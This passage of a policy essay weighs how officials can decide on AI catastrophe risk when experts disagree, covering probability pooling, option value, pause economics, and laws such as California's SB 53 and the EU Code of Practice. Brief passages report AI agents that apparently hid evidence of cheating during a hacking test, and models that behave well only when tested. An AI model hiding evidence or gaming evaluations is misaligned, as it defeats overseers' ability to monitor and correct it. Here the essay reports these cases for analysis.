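The highest estimate is 7,000 times the lowest, but the decisions on reporting and licensing are the same whichever average is used to pool the estimates. The government can adopt one and reject the other without deciding which experts to believe. It can't decide on safety testing this way, because that decision depends on the technical choice of average.

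The median gives the same results as a vote in which each expert follows her own estimate. Six of the ten would vote for reporting and two would be indifferent, but only three would vote for testing.

### Choosing a pooling rule

The mean has a simple justification. If an official has no idea which of ten experts is right and gives each a one-in-ten chance, then by the rules of probability her own probability of catastrophe should be the mean of their estimates.

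The mean's weakness is that a few people can dominate it. The experts who said 50% and 70% contribute 12 of the 16.2 percentage points, and without them the mean would be 5.3%. Dropping extreme answers doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide how many to drop. Safety testing is still worthwhile if we remove the highest and lowest estimates, which gives a mean of 11.5%, but not if we remove two from each end, which gives 7%.

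One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the official pools their answers or the official pools first and updates the result. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Every expert should then double her odds, and the geometric pool rises from 3.3% to 6.3% in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 22.4% if the experts update first and 27.9% if the official pools first.

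This counts against the mean less than it seems to, because the inconsistency comes from keeping equal weights after evidence that favours some experts over others. The experts who thought a catastrophe likely also gave the discovery a higher probability, so the official should now trust them a little more. If she adjusts their weights accordingly, the mean is 27.9% in either order.

A more serious defect of the geometric mean is that it lets one expert veto every precaution, whatever the other nine think. If the expert who said 0.01% says 0% instead, her odds are zero, so the product of all ten experts' odds is zero and the pooled estimate is too. Likewise, an expert who says 100% would raise the pool to 100%. If she instead said one in a trillion, the pool would fall to about 0.5%, too low to justify even accident reporting. The same change would lower the arithmetic mean by only a thousandth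 of a percentage point.

Analysts can replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends on which number they pick. Replacing a zero with 0.5% gives a pooled estimate of 4.7%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 2.1%. This is awkward for surveys about AI, where whole-number answers don't distinguish between such small probabilities. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice when experts have thought carefully about very small probabilities, but most survey respondents probably haven't.

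### When the spread makes no difference

If the official uses the mean and everyone agrees on the size of the loss, the spread of the estimates is not in itself a reason to act or to wait. If all ten experts had said 16.2%, the expected loss would be 16.2 units, the same as for the divided panel, and safety testing would still save 1.62 units at a cost of 1.

Spread can still affect the decision indirectly, by raising the mean. If the most worried expert goes from 70% to 90%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 18.2%. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when the typical estimate is low, wider disagreement tends to push the mean up. But the spread matters here only through the mean, so a panel that unanimously said 18.2% would change the decision just as much.

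The experts may also disagree about the loss. Suppose the two most worried experts expect a loss of 200 units, perhaps because they have extinction in mind, while the other eight expect 100. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives 19.5 units. Multiplying each expert's probability by her own estimate of the loss, then averaging the results, gives 28.2. The second calculation is right because it reflects the fact that the experts who think the catastrophe is more likely also think it would be worse.

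Disagreement about how well the measure works can have the opposite effect. The same two experts might believe that testing hardly helps, because dangerous systems will behave well in tests. If they think testing would remove only 1% of the risk, its average saving falls from 1.62 units to 0.54, and it is no longer worth adopting. An official who asks experts only how worried they are could therefore adopt a measure that the most worried experts consider nearly useless.

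### Extra weight for disputed odds

Many people do care about spread. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People who can win a prize by drawing red often prefer the known mix, and they still prefer it when the prize is for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both choices.

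This preference for known odds over unknown or disputed ones, other things equal, is called ambiguity aversion. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it among three effects that may support precaution, the other two of which concern learning.

A simple formula for ambiguity aversion uses only the highest and lowest estimates:

decision probability = w × highest + (1 − w) × lowest

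The weight w expresses how cautious the official is. With w = 1, she uses the highest estimate alone. With w = ½, the combined estimate for the imaginary panel is 35%, and licensing becomes worthwhile, although it failed under all three pooling rules. Licensing is worthwhile for any w above about 0.43.

This formula ignores eight of the ten experts. If all eight changed their estimates to 0.01%, the result would still be 35%. But if the most worried expert went from 70% to 50%, the result would fall to 25% and the formula would no longer support licensing. Whoever chooses the panel could determine the policy by inviting one person with an extreme estimate.

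A better formula uses every expert's estimate. The official works out the expected loss according to each expert, squares it, and averages the squares, which gives extra weight to the largest losses. Without licensing, an expert who gives probability p expects a loss of 100p, and the average square is about 795. With licensing, she expects a loss of 90p + 3, where 3 is the cost of licensing, and the average square falls to about 741, so the official would choose licensing. If all ten experts had said 16.2%, the official would have rejected it, because the figure would have been 263 without licensing and 309 with it. Under this formula, the spread of estimates is therefore a reason for precaution. The official would accept a cost of up to 4.5 units for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, compared with 1.6 if the decision were based only on the mean estimate.

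The best argument for such rules is that 16.2% from a divided panel is much less reliable than 16.2% from accident records, but the mean doesn't show the difference. If the official has trusted the wrong experts, she can correct the mistake later when the danger is an ordinary one, but not when it is extinction.

The main argument against the formulas is that they can favor measures that cost more than they save on average. Licensing costs 3 units and saves an average of 1.62. A government that treated twenty unrelated dangers this way would spend 60 units to avoid average losses of about 32, and could probably have protected people better by spending the money elsewhere. The formulas also don't determine how cautious to be. With the same evidence, an official who uses w = 0.4 gets 28% and rejects licensing, while a colleague who uses 0.5 accepts it.

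Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour precaution either, because experts may also dispute the cost of a measure. Suppose their estimates of the cost of licensing run from 1 to 7 units and still average 3. If we give the lowest and highest estimates equal weight for both the danger and the cost, licensing saves 3.5 units and costs 4, so it is again not worth adopting. An official who weights the extremes this way for the danger of AI but uses a simple average for the cost of regulating it is applying the rule inconsistently.

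### Pausing to find out

Now suppose the official can change her decision when she learns more. The world is either dangerous, with a 30% risk of losing 100 units, or safe, with no risk, and she considers the two equally likely. Stopping AI development means losing 2 units in the first period and 10 more over all later periods combined. By the end of the first period, she will know which world she is in.

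| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | ½ × 30 | 15 |
| Always stop | 2 + 10 | 12 |
| Pause, then stop for good only if the world is dangerous | 2 + ½ × 10 | 7 |
| Proceed, then stop only if the world is dangerous | ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 × s | 5 + 15s |

The letter s stands for the share of the risk that people run before they learn the truth. Pausing is cheaper than proceeding if 5 + 15s is greater than 7, which means that s must exceed 13.3%. (This slightly overstates the cost of proceeding, since nobody would pay to stop AI after a catastrophe. Correcting for that raises the threshold to about 15%.)

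An official who ignored the chance to learn would compare 15 with 12 and stop AI development for good. Once she accounts for learning, stopping permanently and never stopping are both poor choices. Sceptics who want to wait for better evidence are therefore right that the evidence is valuable. But waiting can mean either pausing or building until the evidence arrives. Sceptics usually mean building, which is better than pausing only if little of the danger comes early.

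Unlike before, spread matters in this example. Suppose the risk were either 18% or 12%, which also averages 15%. Stopping for good would be better than proceeding in both cases, since even the lower expected loss from proceeding, 12, exceeds the loss of 10 from stopping. Learning the true risk would be worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision. Learning is valuable when the possible risks are far enough apart that different policies would be best, as with 30% and zero.

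The evidence also has to arrive in time, and experts on AI have so far converged slowly. Suppose the later cost of 10 consists of five more periods at 2 units each, and that the truth takes n periods to emerge. Pausing then costs 6 + n and proceeding costs 6 − n + 15s, where s is the share of the risk that people run before the truth emerges. Pausing costs less if s averages more than 13.3% per period. If the risk were spread evenly over the six periods, that average would be 16.7%, and pausing would cost less however long the learning took.

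The risk is probably not spread evenly across AI systems. If today's systems can't cause a severe loss of control, as the International AI Safety Report found in February 2026, most of the danger lies with later ones. That favours building now and being ready to stop. But this plan works only if people recognise the danger before they build the dangerous systems and can then stop. Officials also need evidence good enough to act on, which may come well before the experts agree.

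### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general principle in the 1970s, in studies of whether to preserve or develop land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible projects, such as clearing a forest.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the reasoning in a two-period model. Clearing a forest now removes it in both periods, while leaving it alone lets people decide later whether to clear it, after they have learned more about what it is worth. An official who uses only today's average estimate of the forest's future value leaves out the benefit of being able to respond to new information, so she underestimates the advantage of preserving it. The missing amount is the quasi-option value, often shortened to option value. It can't be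 negative in this model, because she is always free to ignore what she learns.

In the pause example, stopping now and deciding later costs 12 without new information and 7 with it, so the option value is 5. This would change the decision if stopping cost 8 in the first period instead of 2, and anyone who started building couldn't stop later. Without learning, stopping would then cost 18 and building 15, so the official would build. With learning, a pause would cost 13, less than building, so she should pause.

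If the first period of stopping cost 11, a pause would cost 16 even with learning, and building would be the right choice even though it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher, whom Fisher and Hanemann quote, likewise argued that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual.

In Henry's version, someone who expects more information before her later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people behave this way and found strong support. Bouglet and Vergnaud, in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*, studied decision-makers who know no probabilities and use maximin. Their results resemble the standard ones but differ importantly in size.

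Option value favours precaution only if building is harder to undo than stopping. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives climate policy as a case in which both choices are partly irreversible, since people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or the climate they had before the warming. The same is true of AI. Nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and a country that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a rival.

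The few attempts to measure option value give mixed results. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. There, option value was a reason to delay environmental protection, because the commitment was to spend money on it.

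### If only building teaches

The pause example assumes that people learn as much during a pause as they would by building. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the knowledge doesn't come from the project. For example, a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. But an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. This is dependent learning, and it strengthens the case for at least some development.

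Some people think AI safety is more like drilling for oil, because nobody can study the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet. If they are right, the official learns nothing from a pause. When it ends, she must either stop for good, at a total cost of 12, or start building after wasting 2 units. Building from the start costs 5 + 15s, which is less than 12 when s is below 46.7%.

A pause might also teach the official something but not necessarily settle the question. The table is based on the assumption that one period of building always reveals the truth. If the pause teaches her nothing, she then either stops for good or builds until she knows the truth, whichever has the lower expected loss.

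| Chance that a pause reveals the truth | Pausing is cheaper if s is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3% |
| 75% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 26.7% |
| 25% | 38.3% |
| 0% | 46.7% |

Supporters of a pause therefore need to explain what people would learn from it. They can point out that much safety research uses existing models, as the laboratory studies of deception did, and could continue while nobody builds stronger ones. Opponents can answer that these models may differ from future ones in ways that matter for safety.

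Dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information, does not justify building at full speed either. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much development is needed to get the information. An oil company, for example, needs to drill only a few exploratory wells. If most of the knowledge about advanced AI would come from a few closely guarded test systems, that would justify building those systems but not releasing them to the public.

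Two economic models of AI lead to different conclusions, largely because their assumptions about learning differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume society learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes people discover harms only by using AI, and generally favours faster adoption.

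Numbers make the second result clearer. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it also does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, people should adopt it if the chance of harm is below 33%. If using AI everywhere would reveal any harm, and people could then abandon it, they should adopt it fully at up to 49%, because a bad first period would at least be informative. If they could not abandon it, they should adopt it fully only below 21%, and more gradually at somewhat higher risks. (These thresholds follow from the payoffs in the 2024 draft, whose formula for the reversible case has a sign error.)

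Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and correct. People can learn about the risk of extinction from building AI only through less severe incidents that serve as warnings, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what people would learn from a pause. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

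In Gan's main scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of a catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it may take at most 30. By the end, safety research must have cut the danger to about 1/57 of what it would otherwise be, which means halving it nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months. If the research were half as productive, the reduction would take more than 34 months, so no policy could keep both promises.

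Doing research first works well in this model if the research is productive enough. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts developing a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. When research is just productive enough for such a plan to keep both promises, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than on measurements, so they mainly show how the parts of the problem affect one another.

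Gan also shows why the design of a pause matters. During a pause, companies avoid the risks of training stronger models, but their existing models may still do harm. Companies add nothing to safety knowledge if they use all their computing power to serve customers, as one proposal suggests, but they may learn a lot if they move the computing power they had used to develop models into safety research.

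### When expected learning justifies more prevention now

Many harms build up gradually, so what people do today affects how much danger they face later, even if they can change course. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* whether expecting better science should make society more or less careful with such a risk now.

They imagine a product that may turn out to be toxic. People use it in two periods, and any damage comes in the second, in proportion to total use across both. Two societies start with the same beliefs about the danger, but one expects to learn more before the second period. If that society ought to use less of the product than the other in the first period, the prospect of learning justifies early prevention.

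The prospect of better information gives people a reason to use more of the product today and a reason to use less. Better information will let them choose the right level of use later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But they will also use a lot after good news and little after bad, which makes their future more uncertain. People often prepare for an uncertain future by saving, which here means using less today.

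The balance depends on v, the function that gives the value people get from each level of consumption in the second period. Gollier and colleagues use two standard measures:

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save against an uncertain future.

Better information justifies more prevention now if prudence (P) is at least twice risk aversion (A). The result holds for small risks, for risks with only two possible levels of damage, and for a common family of value functions.

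The best-known members of that family have constant relative risk aversion, written γ. For them, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. This means that doubling people's consumption must not reduce the value of an extra dollar by more than half. The condition holds at γ = 0.5, where P is three times A, but fails at γ = 2, where P is only one and a half times A. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the condition holds.

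In their numerical example, the two levels of damage are equally likely at first. With γ = 0.5, people who expect information that would shift those odds to 70–30 cut their first-period use from 10 units to 4. If they can't remove the toxic product once they have used it, they cut their use to below 2 units, because they also want to keep their options open. With γ = 1, learning has no effect unless this irreversibility matters. With γ = 2, the prospect of learning leads people to use more of the product now, at least when they can remove it later.

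Expecting to know more later is therefore not in itself a reason to wait, nor a general reason to act early. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They argue that expected learning can still favour keeping options open when the condition fails, and that real exceptions are rare. The two papers' conclusions are closer than they seem. For the family of value functions described above, the condition must hold for every form of new information to increase prevention, but a particular discovery may justify more prevention without it.

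The model fits AI catastrophe only loosely. It describes damage that grows with use and that people live through, so it suits a gradual handover of decisions to AI better than sudden extinction. Unlike the model, the pause example adds up expected costs without risk aversion or prudence, and learning matters there only because the official can still change course.

The value of γ also affects whether AI is worth any risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if nobody can remove the risk. In their model, this result can be reversed only if the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, which under constant relative risk aversion requires γ to be 1 or less. Expected learning supports early prevention for these same values of γ, so someone who assumes a low γ to argue for acting early also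 has to accept that enormous wealth could, in principle, make up for a chance of extinction.

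## How policies decide when experts are divided

In making AI policy, legislators and regulators decide who has to prove what, and what must happen before a duty or a ban applies. They usually do this without pooling experts' probabilities or calculating option values. Their choices largely determine whether disagreement among experts helps AI developers or counts against them.

Politicians, regulators and campaigners have taken four main approaches since 2024.

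| Approach | Main example | Who must show what | What starts action | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on demonstrated danger | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Supporters of regulation must show that the threat is real | Empirical evidence of a threat | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Produce evidence first | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Developers must disclose how they handle risks, but need not show that their models are safe | The size of the model and the company | SB 53 in force since January 2026, RAISE Act due to take effect in January 2027 |
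| Manage the disputed risk | EU Code of Practice | Developers must justify their judgement that the risks are acceptable | The model's capabilities | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Require consensus on safety | Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters of superintelligence must convince scientists and the public | Nothing further, since the ban would apply from the start | A petition with no legal force |

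### Waiting for demonstrated danger

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm before any had occurred. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

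Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but insisted that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He cited federal guidance on "demonstrable risks" and more than a dozen state bills on "specific, known risks" as examples of good practice.

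Newsom did not mention disagreement among experts, but a risk that many of them consider implausible is unlikely to count as demonstrable. Their disagreement would therefore usually favour the developer under this standard.

It is unclear how much evidence would have satisfied him. He also asked for "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means data on how quickly they are improving. Such an analysis could justify rules against harms that haven't happened yet. But if only known risks count, the state could not have acted in 2024 to prevent loss of control, which no system could yet cause.

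Some of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 had little to do with the strength of the evidence. He complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. His point about smaller models supports a broader law rather than waiting for more evidence.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from his office, he noted that the companies themselves acknowledge that the risks are real and rapidly increasing. He told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the kinds of harm the bill covered, and that AI could make it easier to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. This argument supports rules against misuse better than rules against loss of control, which could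 happen without anyone intending harm.

A rule that officials act only on demonstrated danger keeps the public from paying for precautions against imaginary threats. Its main weakness is that developers hold much of the relevant evidence. If officials wait for that evidence before requiring developers to share it, they may not get it.

### A wider idea of evidence

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help California decide how to govern AI. One was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Their team's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), neither supported nor opposed any particular law. Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how much weight to give estimates of catastrophe, both reviewed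 the draft.

Bommasani and colleagues write that AI could do severe and possibly irreversible harm, that experts disagree about how probable this is, and that California must "nonetheless" find ways to govern AI. They place loss of control among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing. They report that some experts think such risks are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within months.

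They depart from the veto message mainly by counting more things as evidence. Besides observed harms, they would use simulations, adversarial tests (in which people deliberately try to make a system fail) and comparisons with history. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

This example shows that a prediction can be enough, but it doesn't show that current predictions about AI are enough. Physicists can forecast the effects of a bomb because they have well-tested theories of how it works. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a more capable AI system would do, which is one reason they disagree.

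The early internet is one historical comparison. By 1976, researchers were warning that its computers were insecure. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Officials mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses in its design were hard to remove.

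The internet case is good evidence that early neglect can be harmful. However, Bommasani and colleagues chose it, along with tobacco and fossil fuels, knowing that the warnings had been right. An official who hears a warning today doesn't know whether it is right. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that no two cases are entirely parallel.

Bommasani and colleagues also advise officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of older technologies such as search engines. This is useful for assessing biological weapons, since a search engine may provide some of the same help, but less useful for loss of control, because older technologies pose hardly any such risk.

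They respond to the evidence dilemma by proposing laws that produce evidence. They recommend that developers publish more about their models, that outside researchers get access to those models, and that governments collect reports of harm and protect whistleblowers.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California put much of this advice into law with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as partly codifying the California Report. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026.

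AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

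SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks largely unsupervised, or evades control. This threshold is far below extinction, so a company could have duties under the law even if everyone agreed that AI would never wipe out humanity.

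SB 53 mostly avoids the experts' dispute. Officials don't have to decide whether a model is dangerous, because its duties depend on computing power and revenue. Each company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a sceptical company can set them higher than a worried one. The law doesn't require a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

#### What counts as an incident

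Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which excludes the near misses from which researchers would learn most about whether a worse incident is likely.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much depends on a law's wording. It apparently injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control under SB 53, but it might count under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and the UN panel found that the agents had tried to hide the evidence of cheating.

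Even so, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Experts could disagree about whether it does, depending on whether they regard the break-in as a sign of misalignment or as a failure of basic cybersecurity. Deciding what to report therefore means judging the question that divides the experts, and the developer makes that judgment first.

A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote, includes cases where a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The break-in would easily qualify, but so might many ordinary software faults. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are. An official estimate would at least give the experts the same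 assessment to criticise.

#### Whether the evidence can settle anything

Researchers who disagree about AI catastrophe may see little of the information collected under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but it may leave out details that would help researchers judge how an AI system behaved.

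The law also doesn't automatically impose stricter rules in response to any finding. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. But if the reports were alarming, legislators would have to pass another law, probably while experts still disagreed about what the reports meant.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee included annual outside audits from 2030, but the final text does not. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

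Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law, SB 53, against ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more favourable, treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. Both assessments could be right, because disclosure may be a sensible first step but won't prevent a catastrophe that happens before anyone acts on what companies disclose.

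New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach. Her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. WXXI News and Mondaq report that developers must register from November 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in two large states might better withstand attempts to override them with federal law.

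### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union requires developers to manage the risk of loss of control, whether or not they believe in it. Its AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to fulfil them. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. Companies may choose whether to use it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the duties are binding. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later.

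The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory that considers loss of control implausible still has to develop scenarios for it, test its models, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

#### What the recital on precaution requires

The Code explains the reasons for its rules in recitals, one of which covers the precautionary principle. In it, signatories recognise the principle's importance "particularly for systemic risks for which the lack or quality of scientific data" rules out a complete assessment. They therefore accept that they should consider current trends in AI research, development and adoption when identifying risks.

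The recital makes fairly modest use of the principle. It treats incomplete data as a reason to consider dangers that future models may create, but it does not require a ban or any other particular remedy. Another recital says that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk.

The recital is also about missing or poor data, not disagreement. It clearly covers experts who disagree because the data are incomplete, but it may not cover people who would interpret complete data differently because of their priors. This hardly matters for loss of control, since the Code lists that risk anyway.

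#### Who decides what is acceptable

Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For loss of control, they must define measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and explain what safeguards each level would require. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before putting the model on the market.

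The judgement must include a safety margin for testing errors, improvements in the model after the test, and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company considers models acceptable if they score below 60 on a test of autonomous replication, but earlier tests have given scores up to 15 points too low. With a 15-point margin, a model that scored 50 would be treated as if it had scored 65, which is over the limit. Greater uncertainty therefore leads to stricter treatment, although the Code does not say how large the margin should be.

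Two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions, because the Code lets them express their estimates in words such as "moderate" and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. In effect, the EU requires companies to take loss of control seriously but lets them propose how much risk is too much.

The AI Office therefore needs enough expertise to challenge a weak justification. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. But under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

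The Code is stricter than SB 53 about incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt, so a case like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. Stix and colleagues also note that loss of control under the Code can be reversible, which lets regulators learn from cases that people contain.

### Prohibition until scientists agree

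In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable.

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports over 50,000 signatories. One of them, writing in Asia Times, interprets the Statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 open letter, which requested a temporary pause.

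Under the Statement, developers may not build superintelligence until there is a consensus that it is safe, so any serious disagreement keeps the ban in place. This reverses the argument that governments need a consensus on danger before they restrict AI.

#### Whether the test could be met

The Statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, or how low the risk must be. Suppose it required nine in ten AI researchers to put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome below 1%. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put that chance at 10% or more, so at least four in ten would have to lower their estimates more than tenfold.

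That may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers were forecasting what will happen as AI advances, not judging a project that had passed a careful safety review. They might give a much lower figure for a system whose workings they understood.

People who disagree can converge quickly if they get strong reassuring evidence. It is harder to see where that evidence would come from while superintelligence is illegal. Researchers could study weaker systems or try to prove mathematically that a design is controllable, but they couldn't observe a superintelligence directly.

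Moderately good news would not be enough to produce what most people would call a consensus on safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant would still give a 6% chance of catastrophe if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates.

The public could also reject superhuman AI after scientists had agreed it was safe. Some governments banned genetically modified crops even though scientists almost unanimously considered them safe. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. If people insist on literal proof, they may never be satisfied.

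The test could be met in principle, but nobody can say when, so the prohibition might be permanent in practice. Some supporters would accept that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that a halt might last decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies strictly control dangers, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

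That argument is persuasive to someone who accepts the 10% figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could think that decades without more capable AI would do more harm than they prevent. The Statement offers no way to settle this disagreement except to keep the ban.

#### What a ban would involve

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to show how a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Because better methods can make models more capable without more computing power, the coalition would also restrict some research. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

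These approaches set different thresholds for training compute, so a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be illegal under the draft treaty, presumed to carry systemic risk under European Union law, and too small for SB 53 to cover.

A ban also fails if only cautious countries observe it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and no country appears to have adopted the ban since.

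### Measures that both camps can accept

Some measures are worthwhile on a wide range of estimates, so governments can adopt them without deciding which experts are right.

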